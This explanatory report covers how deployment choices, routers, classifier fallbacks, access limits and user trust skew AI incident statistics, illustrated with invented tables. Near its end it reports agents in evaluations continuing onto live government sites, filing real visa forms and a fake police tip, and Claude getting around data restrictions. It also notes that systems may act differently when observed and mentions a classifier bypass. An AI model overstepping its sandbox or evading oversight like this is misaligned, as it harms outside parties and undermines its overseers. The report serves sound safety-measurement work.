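# How deployment selection distorts safety conclusions drawn from field data on AI

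## Why a raw incident rate does not measure how safe an AI system is

Deployment selection occurs when people decide where to use an AI system based on that system's traits. A company may send its hardest requests to its most capable model. A hospital may keep a new tool away from its sickest patients until the staff trust it. These choices are usually sensible, but they mean that two widely used AI systems rarely do the same work, so differences between their safety records partly reflect differences in the work.

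Field data are incident reports, monitoring logs and usage statistics from AI systems in real use. Demand for them is growing. The European Union's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents and to monitor high-risk systems after release. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the Act does not specify how to analyse the results.

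The setting of a use is the user, the task, the system's tools and permissions, and the oversight around it. For example, a student asking a chatbot about an essay is a different setting from an unsupervised software agent with permission to delete files on a company's servers. Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could occur, counted in conversations, agent sessions or miles driven. The crude rate is all incidents divided by all exposure, with no adjustment for setting. A setting-specific rate is the same fraction within one kind of setting.

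An incident rate, which divides incidents by the amount of use, already avoids one problem with raw counts. Mengesha and colleagues explain that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Their example is conversations in which people in the United States tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Total harm therefore rose by about two-thirds, while harm per conversation fell by nearly half.

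These estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and they probably overstate the level of harm because OpenAI measured its share of bad responses on conversations it described as challenging. The framework gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. The distinction between total harm and harm per use does not depend on the exact numbers.

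### What a crude rate is made of

Harm per use still depends on what kind of use it was. Write R_m for the crude rate of a system m, r_m(x) for its rate in setting x, and P(x|m) for the share of its exposure that falls in setting x. Then

R_m = Σ_x P(x|m) · r_m(x)

The formula follows from counting the incidents in each setting. The number of incidents in setting x is the system's total exposure multiplied by the share of exposure in x and the incident rate in x. Adding these counts across settings and dividing by total exposure gives the crude rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) derives the same expression for recovery rates in medicine from the law of total probability.

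A raw incident rate is an average of the system's rates in each setting, weighted by its mix of settings. Two systems can have different raw rates because they behave differently in the same settings, because they work in different settings, or both. Readers cannot tell which from the raw rates alone. With two systems and two kinds of setting, there are six unknowns (four setting-specific rates and two mixes) but only two raw rates from which to work them out.

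Suppose two models each handle 1,000,000 conversations, some ordinary and some high-risk. Model B causes incidents at twice Model A's rate in both kinds of conversation, but Model A receives ten times as many high-risk conversations.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 ordinary conversations | 2 | 4 |
| High-risk conversations | 100,000 | 10,000 |
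| Incidents per 100,000 high-risk conversations | 200 | 400 |
| Expected incidents in total | 218 | 79.6 |
| Crude rate per 100,000 conversations | 21.8 | 7.96 |

On the crude rates Model A looks 2.7 times worse. It is half as harmful in every setting in the table.

Standardisation corrects the comparison by applying the same mix of high-risk and low-risk conversations to both models. Of the 2,000,000 conversations the two models handled together, 110,000, or 5.5%, were high-risk. With that pooled mix, Model A's rate would be 0.945 × 2 + 0.055 × 200, or 12.9 per 100,000, and Model B's would be 25.8. Using the pooled mix is a convention. Model A's own mix would give rates of 21.8 and 43.6, and Model B's would give 3.98 and 7.96. The ratio stays at one half because Model B's rate is double Model A's in both settings.

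In practice, neither model may be safer in every setting. Suppose that Model A caused 8 incidents per 100,000 ordinary conversations instead of 2, with every other rate unchanged. It would then be worse than Model B at ordinary work and better at high-risk work. With 1% high-risk traffic, the standardised rates would be 9.9 for Model A and 8.0 for Model B. With 10%, they would be 27.2 and 43.6, so the ranking would depend on the traffic mix. An analyst who published only one standardised figure would hide the most useful finding, which is that each model is safer in a different setting.

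### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call the reversal in the table Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the whole group. Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951. In Simpson's figures, a treatment raises the recovery rate from 57% to 61% among men and from 40% to 44% among women, but in the whole group the recovery rate is 50% with or without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case from the early months of Covid-19. The share of recorded cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China because the people infected in Italy's recorded cases were older, yet within every age group the share was higher in China.

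A reversal cannot happen if both systems have the same mix of settings, which is the basic reason random assignment works. It also cannot happen if one system's highest rate in any setting is lower than the other's lowest. The invented models do not meet this second condition, because Model A has 200 incidents per 100,000 high-risk conversations and Model B has 4 per 100,000 ordinary ones. When rates vary this much between settings, a small difference in mix is enough to cause a reversal. Model A's crude rate exceeds Model B's once high-risk conversations make up more than about 3% of Model A's traffic.

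Using simulations, Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated that a randomly generated table of figures has a less than 3% chance of showing a full reversal. This offers little reassurance for AI, because operators do not assign systems to settings at random. A comparison can also mislead badly without reversing. If 2% of Model A's conversations were high-risk, its crude rate would be 5.96 against Model B's 7.96, and a reader would conclude that Model A was a quarter less harmful when it was actually half as harmful.

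### The causal question

Whether one AI system is safer than another is a causal question about what would have happened in the same settings with the other system. Potential outcomes, a notation from causal inference, make this question precise. For each conversation, let Y(A) equal 1 if an incident would occur with Model A handling it and 0 if not, and define Y(B) the same way for Model B. Only one model handled each conversation, so the logs contain only one of the two values. The causal effect of using Model A instead of Model B is the average of Y(A) minus Y(B) over a single set of conversations.

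A crude comparison subtracts the average of Y(B) in the conversations Model B received from the average of Y(A) in the conversations Model A received. This difference is the sum of an effect and a bias. In the invented example, Model B would have caused 43.6 incidents per 100,000 in Model A's conversations, so the effect of Model A on its own traffic is 21.8 − 43.6 = −21.8. The bias is Model B's rate in Model A's traffic minus its rate in its own, or 43.6 − 7.96 = +35.6. The crude difference is therefore +13.8, and Model A looks worse because the difference in the work is larger than Model A's real benefit.

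The figure of 43.6 is an estimate made by applying Model B's recorded rates to Model A's mix of conversations. It is valid only if, within both the high-risk and ordinary categories, the conversations that went to Model A were about as dangerous as those that went to Model B. If an operator had sent the most dangerous of the high-risk conversations to Model A, 43.6 would be too low and the adjusted comparison would still be unfair to Model A. Every adjustment for setting depends on a similar assumption about what the recorded categories leave out.

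Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the algorithm arrange follow-up appointments for patients with high predicted risk. When these appointments prevent readmissions, correct warnings look like false alarms in the records, and the algorithm appears less accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues argue that anyone monitoring such a system should define its performance in terms of what would happen under a given treatment before choosing what to measure. They also describe a form of deployment selection, in which clinicians may consult the algorithm only for more difficult cases, or only for groups of patients in which they believe it does well.

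### Two causal diagrams

Epidemiologists draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to show why adjusting for some variables removes bias while adjusting for others creates it. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses these diagrams to distinguish confounding from selection bias.

Confounding comes from a common cause. Smoking, for example, makes people more likely to carry matches and more likely to get lung cancer, so people who carry matches get lung cancer more often even though the matches do not cause it. With AI systems, the riskiness of a setting influences both which system is used and whether an incident occurs. Even if two systems were equally harmful, the one used in riskier settings would have the higher crude incident rate. The remedy is to compare systems within a single kind of setting, where the choice of system no longer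 carries information about the setting, just as matches no longer predict cancer among smokers alone.

Selection bias, as Hernán and colleagues define it, comes from selecting on a common effect of two variables. Suppose a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population at large. In a study restricted to people with heart disease, patients without the variant are more likely than other patients to be smokers, because something else probably caused their disease. The restriction has created an association between the variant and smoking. Joseph Berkson noticed that two unrelated diseases can similarly appear related among inpatients when either disease can bring a person into hospital.

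The same thing can happen when an analyst works only with the AI conversations that reached a database. Suppose two equally safe systems each have 100 incidents in a million conversations, and every incident enters the database. The first system has a sensitive monitor that also sends in 900 harmless conversations, while the second has a lax monitor that sends in 100 harmless ones. Incidents then make up 10% of the first system's entries and 50% of the second's. The second system appears five times as dangerous in the database because both the choice of system and the occurrence of an incident affect whether a conversation is included.

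Despite its name, deployment selection mostly produces confounding, because it acts through a common cause before any incident occurs. Selection bias in the strict sense arises afterwards, when only some uses enter the data. A single study can have both biases, and a larger sample corrects neither, because it shrinks associations that arise by chance but not those that arise from the causal structure.

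The diagrams also imply that an analyst should describe the setting by features that were fixed before the system acted, such as the user's first message, the task, or the permissions an administrator had granted. If a classifier instead reads whole conversations and labels some of them high-risk, some may have become high-risk because of what the model wrote in its earlier replies. Comparing two models only on conversations with that label would remove part of the harm under study from the comparison. It could also add selection bias, because both the model's conduct and the user's state of mind would affect the label.

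### Confounding by indication and channelling

Drug-safety researchers worked on this problem long before chatbot logs existed. Olli Miettinen's work introduced the term "confounding by indication" to epidemiology in the early 1980s, an indication being the medical reason for giving a treatment. For example, doctors more readily prescribe blood-pressure drugs to the patients whose blood pressure worries them most, and those patients have more strokes. A raw comparison of stroke rates between people who take the drugs and people who do not can therefore make a useful drug look worthless or harmful.

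The bias is worst when the outcome being studied is the one the treatment is meant to prevent, because patients are then treated based on their risk of that outcome. It is often weak for unrelated side effects. For example, whether a blood-pressure drug gives a patient a dry cough has little to do with how high their blood pressure was. The same is true of AI incidents. If an operator sends conversations about self-harm to one model because it handles them best, a comparison of how often models give harmful replies about self-harm will be heavily confounded. A comparison of how often they invent legal citations would probably be affected little.

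Channelling is the form of this bias that involves rival drugs. Petri and Urquhart (1991), in *Channeling bias in the interpretation of drug effects*, observed that a new drug's claimed advantages may lead doctors to prescribe it to patients who already have particular health problems, which observers then wrongly attribute to the drug. For AI systems, the two terms describe the same problem. People use a system for certain cases because of how risky those cases are, and that risk then shows up in the system's record.

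Painkillers are a well-documented example. Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) can cause bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. Manufacturers developed a newer class, the coxibs, to be gentler on the gut, so doctors gave them to the patients whose guts were most at risk. *Application of a propensity score to adjust for channelling bias with NSAIDs* (2004) followed patients who received prescriptions between 1987 and 2000, and found that those on newer drugs were older and more likely to have a history of gut trouble. Adjusting for these differences lowered the estimated risks of the newer drugs. After adjustment, the risk of bleeding with coxibs was 0.36 times that with older NSAIDs (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.97). For meloxicam, another newer drug, it was 0.84 times (0.60 to 1.17), which is compatible with no difference.

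The coxib estimate is weak evidence on its own because it rests on only 1,600 patient-years of use, against 628,000 for the older drugs. But there are also randomised trials, whose results channelling cannot have affected. Moore, Derry and colleagues (2006), in *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm*, reviewed three large trials with 34,460 patients, along with several meta-analyses, and found about half as many serious gut problems with coxibs as with NSAIDs. They also examined three large observational studies. In all three, the coxib patients started with more risk factors, and after adjustment their risk of hospital admission for bleeding was about half that of the NSAID patients.

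This case suited adjustment well because medical records commonly contain the features that had guided the doctors, such as age and earlier gut trouble, and the result could be checked against the trials.

### Three questions that need different estimates

People who ask whether an AI system is safe may want to know any of several things, and no single rate answers them all.

A buyer choosing between two models for the same job wants to know which one is safer in the same settings. The buyer can find out by comparing the models' incident rates within each setting, or their rates standardised to the mix of settings the buyer expects. In the invented example, Model A is safer by this comparison, and the crude rates would mislead the buyer.

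A public health agency may care more about how much harm a deployment actually causes. The crude figures are the right starting point for that question, because Model A's 218 incidents affected people however difficult its work was. Standardising the figure would remove real harm from the account. But the harm that the deployment caused also depends on what would have happened without it, which a count of incidents doesn't show. Mengesha and colleagues similarly call for analyses of net harm, which subtract the harm that an AI system prevents by replacing something worse.

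Confusing the buyer's question with the agency's can lead to more incidents. A regulator who sees crude rates of 21.8 for Model A and 7.96 for Model B might order Model A off the market and leave Model B to take over its traffic. Before the order, the two models together cause about 298 incidents in 2,000,000 conversations. Afterwards, Model B alone would cause about 516. Withdrawing Model B instead would have reduced the total to about 258.

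The crude rate also does not measure how a system would behave in settings where it has not been used. A company may want to give a chatbot the power to make payments, or to offer teenagers a tool made for office workers. In the identity, a setting with no exposure has a weight of zero, so the crude rate would be the same whether the system was harmless or dangerous there. Standardisation fails too, because it needs each system's incident rate in every setting to which it gives weight.

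Very little exposure provides almost as little evidence as none. If Model B had handled 100 high-risk conversations instead of 10,000, it would be expected to have 0.4 incidents there, and the log would most likely show none. A clean record over 100 independent conversations is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000, which is more than seven times Model B's rate in the example. An operator who keeps a system out of dangerous settings because it seems unfit for them will therefore collect almost no evidence of how unfit it is. Any forecast for those settings has to come from tests, experiments, or an argument that the new setting resembles a familiar one.

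## How AI systems end up in riskier or safer settings because of their own traits

Operators help decide where an AI system works. Developers also restrict who may use a model, users pick the model that suits them, and an agent can move between settings during a task. All of these link a system's traits to the risk of its settings, but some raise the crude rate and others lower it.

Behaviour genetics, the study of how genes and surroundings shape people, offers a way to classify the routes from an AI system's traits to its setting. Plomin, DeFries and Loehlin (1977) distinguished three ways in which a child's genes become correlated with the child's surroundings. In a passive correlation, the parents supply both, as when musical parents pass on their genes and fill the house with instruments. In a reactive correlation, other people respond to the child's traits, as when a teacher offers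 a musical child extra lessons. In an active correlation, the child seeks out the surroundings, perhaps by joining an orchestra. Scarr and McCartney (1983) called the reactive kind "evocative", and argued that passive correlations matter less as children grow up and active ones matter more.

Gene-environment correlation applies to AI only by analogy. In the passive form, the developer stands in for the parents, because it both trains the model and decides, through routers and access rules, where the model will work. Users' choices are evocative because they respond to the model's traits, and the active form is the agent's own conduct. The analogy is loosest for developers, because AI companies test their models and choose settings partly on the results, while parents do not test a child before choosing its home.

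### Routers and fallbacks

A router is software that selects which model answers a request. OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. According to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, when a conversation becomes sensitive or emotional, the system may switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router selects a model for each message, and the switch is temporary. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), messages showing acute distress had been going to reasoning models, but many would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster.

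OpenAI sends users in distress to the model it considers better at handling distress, and it had some evidence for this choice. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians who compared replies in difficult mental health conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The better model therefore receives more of the users who are in danger, which raises its crude rate of bad outcomes.

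The effect can be large even though such messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 500,000 messages, including 250 of these. If the older model replies badly to 2% of them and the newer one to 1%, we would expect 5 bad replies from the older model and 2.5 from the newer one. If a router instead sends all 500 to the newer model, the expected total falls from 7.5 to 5, but all 5 are in the newer model's record and none are in the older model's.

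No real router catches every such message. OpenAI notes that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. The messages a router misses stay with the model the user selected, so that model's remaining incidents come disproportionately from people whose distress was hard to detect. Because routing happens message by message, several models can also contribute to one conversation. If a user's condition gets worse over fifty replies, forty from one model and ten from another, an analyst who counts incidents by conversation has no obvious way to decide which model to assign the incident to.

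A fallback sends a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. Anthropic built one into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for misuse. At launch, requests they flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival) went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had set them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests.

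Anthropic's fallback sends dangerous requests from Fable 5 to Opus because Fable 5 is more capable and could give an attacker more help. ChatGPT's router, by contrast, sends dangerous conversations to a model chosen for its skill in handling them. The fallback lowers Fable 5's crude rate of incidents in the flagged fields and raises Opus's. Fable 5 still answers the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers let through, which are mostly harmless but include any that an attacker has disguised well. A low rate of cyber misuse for Fable 5 is therefore as much evidence about the classifiers as about the model.

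Which requests get flagged also changes over time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, introduced at the end of June, that blocks a bypass Amazon researchers had found but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened a different safeguard in August, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

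An update like this can change the fallback model's record without any change in the model. Suppose that 100,000 biology requests fell back before the update. Of these, 10,000 were on subjects useful for both medicine and weapons, with 100 incidents per 100,000 requests, and 90,000 were harmless, with 1 per 100,000. The fallback model's rate on these requests would be 10.9 per 100,000. If the update then leaves 85,000 of the harmless requests with Fable 5, the rate on the remaining 15,000 will be 67 per 100,000. The fallback model would look six times as dangerous because it had lost its easy work. (The same abrupt change could also serve as a natural experiment.)

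### The requested model and the answering model

When a request falls back, the user has asked for one model and received an answer from another. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that usage statistics recorded under the requested model will be wrong whenever this happens. The details make the error easy to commit:

- After one fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to Opus, and the text of those replies carries no marker of the switch.
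- If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 halfway through a reply, Opus can continue from the unfinished text, so that two models write one answer.
- If several agents work in one session, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to Opus.

A detailed usage record shows which models worked on each turn, but an incident report from a user probably will not include it.

A model's incident rate can depend heavily on whether requests are labeled by the model the user requested or the model that answered. In an invented example, users send 1,000,000 requests to a main model and another 1,000,000 directly to its fallback model. The main model answers 950,000, with 5 incidents per 100,000, and the other 50,000 are flagged and go to the fallback model. The fallback model has 100 incidents per 100,000 on those flagged requests and 10 per 100,000 on direct requests. The rates per 100,000 are 9.75 for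 the main model and 10 for the fallback model when counted by requested model, but 5 and 14.3 when counted by answering model.

Both counts can be useful. A customer deciding whether to buy the main model with its safeguards wants to know what happens to people who request it, while a researcher studying each model's behavior needs to know which model wrote each reply. But neither count shows how the two models compare in the same settings, because only the fallback model handles flagged requests.

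Professional testers ran into this problem within days of Fable 5's release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer. Software using Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, unless its developer had turned on the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with Opus answering the flagged questions and at 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The difference moved the model from second place to ninety-fourth.

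Field data on safety have the same ambiguity, except that a refusal looks like a safe outcome in a log of harmful replies, whereas it counts against a model in a test of ability. Two companies that use the same model could therefore report different incident rates on dangerous subjects because only one had turned on the fallback.

### Access and release

Developers also decide who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

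The effect on the crude rate depends on the kind of incident. Vetted defenders are much less likely than the general public to attempt a crime, so the restriction should lower the rate of deliberate misuse, but that low rate would be poor evidence for opening the model to everyone. Defenders also use the model on important software, where a mistake can do more damage than in a hobby project, so a serious accident among them would be weak evidence that the model is unusually error-prone.

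Systems that share a model can have different field records because of their settings and safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. It says the two should therefore be about equally well aligned, meaning that they act as their developer intends to about the same degree. If their incident rates differ in the field, the cause must lie in the users, the tasks or the safeguards. An analyst has to decide whether "the system" means the underlying model or the model together with its safeguards, because a classifier that blocks harmful replies is part of the product but does not change what the model writes.

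Governments can also affect who uses a model. On June 12, 2026, the United States applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after it learned of the bypass that Amazon had found. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mythos 5 returned first, to a set of American organisations, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anyone comparing incidents in May, June and July would be comparing three different groups of users.

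The strongest restriction is not to release a model at all. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. A shelved model causes no incidents among the public, but it also provides no field data on whether the tests were right. Researchers who want to know how well test scores predict field incidents can study only the models that passed.

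Statisticians call this problem range restriction. It is familiar from university admissions, where entrance exams predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants, because the admitted students have similar exam scores. Let ρ be the correlation between test scores and incident rates that researchers would see if companies released every model. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among released models divided by the standard deviation among all models. Then the correlation among released models is

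ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

The formula assumes that release depends only on the score, and that incident rates fall in a straight line as scores rise, with the same scatter around the line at every score. Among all models, the line accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in incident rates, and scatter accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ². Releasing only high scorers doesn't change the line or the scatter, but it reduces the variation in scores, so the part due to the line shrinks to ρ²u². Dividing this part by the new total variance and taking the square root gives the size of the new correlation. Its sign stays the same.

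Suppose the full correlation is −0.7 and scores follow a bell curve. If companies release the top half of models, u is 0.60 and the correlation among released models is −0.51. If they release the top fifth, u is 0.47 and the correlation is −0.42. The test would then account for 17% of the variance in incident rates instead of 49%. A critic might call it a poor guide to safety, even though the correlation weakened because companies had successfully used the test to screen models.

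The slope of the line, or the change in incidents per point of the score, is a better measure here because this kind of selection doesn't change it. The estimate will be less precise because it comes from fewer models, and their scores are similar. It will also be wrong if companies consider anything besides the score, for example if a company also looks at other evidence, such as outside testers' reports, and shelves a model only when both are bad.

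| Test score (invented figures) | Other evidence | Incidents per 100,000 uses | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Reassuring | 10 | Yes |
| High | Worrying | 30 | Yes |
| Low | Reassuring | 20 | Yes |
| Low | Worrying | 40 | No |

If the four kinds of model were equally common, high scorers would average 20 incidents per 100,000 uses and low scorers 30. Among released models, both groups average 20, so test scores appear unrelated to incident rates. This happens because low scorers are released only when the other evidence in their favour is good, which is selection bias in the strict sense.

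Confounding can further weaken the link between safety test scores and incident rates. If customers give the highest-scoring models their most dangerous work, those models' crude incident rates rise, and high scores on a useful test might even appear to predict more incidents.

### Users' choices

OpenRouter passes users' requests to the model they choose from more than 300 AI models and over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Programming made up another 15% to 20%. The mix of uses differed sharply between different developers' models.

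| Developer | Main uses on OpenRouter in 2025, by share of the developer's tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |
| Qwen | Programming, 40% to 60% |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, 29% each by late 2025 |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80% until late November |

These differences gave the models different opportunities to cause each kind of incident. A model that mostly writes code can delete a company's files but has few chances to encourage a lonely user's delusions, and the reverse is true of a model used mostly for roleplay. An overall ranking of the two by crude incident rate would depend heavily on which kinds of incident the analyst counted.

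Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay because these models often have looser content filters and are easier to customise. This is plausible, but they had no data on users' reasons. If they are right, selection by users has the opposite effect to selection by a safety router. A router sends risky conversations to the safer model, which hides that model's advantage. A loose filter attracts people who want content that a strict filter would block, so the less restrictive model gets the riskier conversations and crude rates exaggerate the difference between the two models.

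The terms on which a model is offered can affect how it is used as much as the model's own traits do. Use of xAI's models broadened from programming into roleplay and other subjects in late November 2025, around the time that some consumer applications began to offer one of the models free. The study did not test whether the free offer caused the change, but the timing is consistent with that explanation. A safety analyst who saw new kinds of incident in those weeks would need to check who the new users were before concluding that the model had changed.

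Users also sort themselves by which models they stop using. Among people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still active in the fifth month, well above the figure for those who started later. According to the study, these models were the first to do certain jobs well enough, and the people with those jobs stayed. If users with badly suited tasks leave, a model's crude rate can fall over time even though the model hasn't changed.

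The OpenRouter figures are a rough guide to risk. The researchers saw only records about conversations, not the conversations themselves. A classifier assigned subjects to about 0.25% of requests after reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The "roleplay" category covers both a harmless fantasy game and an intense attachment to an invented partner. Programming requests often contained more than 20,000 input tokens, against an average of about 6,000 for all requests, so programming makes up a larger share of tokens than of requests. An incident rate per token would therefore make a coding model look safer than a rate per request would.

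### Trust and riskier work

Users also decide how closely to watch a system once they have chosen it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which removes these requests, in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

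Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. An analyst who treated interruptions as a sign of bad behaviour could therefore conclude that the agent behaves worse for users who trust it more.

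The rise in auto-approval probably exaggerates how much individual users' trust grows. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. This hardly matters for the crude rate, because more of the agent's work happens without anyone approving each step whether users become more trusting or the more trusting users are the ones who stay.

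Human involvement also declines as tasks become more complex. Among actions by agents that customers built with Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. These percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

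The work people give Claude Code has changed over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and running live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated market value of the work in an average session rose by 27%. More valuable work is not necessarily riskier, but an error in a live system usually does more harm than an error in a draft. Because the models improved and new users arrived during these months, it is unclear from these figures how much of the change was due to trust.

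Trust of this kind can cancel out an improvement in safety. Suppose that an old agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 actions, and that users who approve every step stop 80% of these, so two per 100,000 actions get through. A new agent takes harmful actions half as often, so its users turn on auto-approval and stop only 20% of them, which lets four per 100,000 through. The crude rate of harmful actions has doubled, even though it would have halved if oversight had stayed the same.

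### The system's own conduct

People, or software that people configured, make the decisions described so far, but an agent can also change its own setting during a task, most simply by stopping to ask for help. Anthropic's autonomy study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. An agent that readily asks when it is uncertain moves some of its riskiest decisions into a setting with more human oversight.

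An agent that asks before deleting files brings about some of its own oversight. An analyst who adjusts for that oversight, as if it had been fixed before the agent acted, will give the agent no credit for asking. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice, so an analyst cannot tell which of them was responsible for the level of oversight from a log that records only the final level.

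Agents can also delegate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 is better at handing work to subagents (further agents that each take part of a task) without being told to. Delegation changes how much exposure a session represents, since one session may now contain the actions of ten agents. Incidents per session could rise while incidents per action stayed the same.

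A chatbot that ends abusive or dangerous conversations early spends less time in its riskiest setting, so its crude rate of harm falls. If users then continue with a rival chatbot, that system's rate may rise. The first company's data would show an improvement even if the total amount of harm had not changed.

A system may also behave differently when it expects people to observe it. If so, records from closely monitored settings would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

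The clearest case of agents continuing a task in a new setting comes from Anthropic's own tests in 2026. The agents were supposed to work in practice environments, but some of these failed to load. The agents then submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department (Cross, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, 2026). They submitted one in May and 19 in August, and none had been processed when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents also sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

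Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved. It groups the incidents with others in which Claude got around restrictions on data or exploited a basic software flaw, and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

The agents reached the live site because the practice environment failed, which was not a trait of the agents, and because they continued instead of stopping. A more cautious agent that stopped at every such failure would have no exposure on live government websites, and so no incident rate there. Comparing the two agents only on their live-site work would leave out the most important difference between them, that only one went there. A fair comparison would start from the assigned task, count every test in which the practice environment failed, and measure how often each agent went on to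 a real site. The 20 applications are only the numerator of that rate. Without the number of failed environments, nobody can tell whether the agents usually continued or rarely did.

Anthropic then changed the setting again by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If no agent files a real form in later tests, the lack of web access will be enough to explain it, whether or not the agents have become more careful.

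## How incidents get into databases and monitoring logs

Deployment selection determines where an AI system is used. Its incidents then go through a further selection, because they can be counted only if someone notices them, reports them and keeps the record. The chance of this differs from one system to another.

Write E for a system's exposure, r for its incident rate, and q for the probability that an incident enters the record. The expected number of recorded incidents is

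C = E × r × q

Dividing the number of recorded incidents by exposure gives the true incident rate multiplied by the fraction of incidents that get recorded. Suppose that in 100,000 sessions each, System A causes 50 incidents and System B causes 100. If A's operator records 80% of incidents and B's operator records 20%, there will be 40 recorded incidents for A and 20 for B. Because its operator watches it more closely, System A looks twice as harmful as System B when it actually causes half as many incidents, an error epidemiologists call detection bias.

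Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a million conversations include 100 incidents, and a monitor catches 80 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. Its log will contain 80 real incidents and about 1,000 false alarms. Halving the real incidents would reduce the number of log entries by less than 4%.

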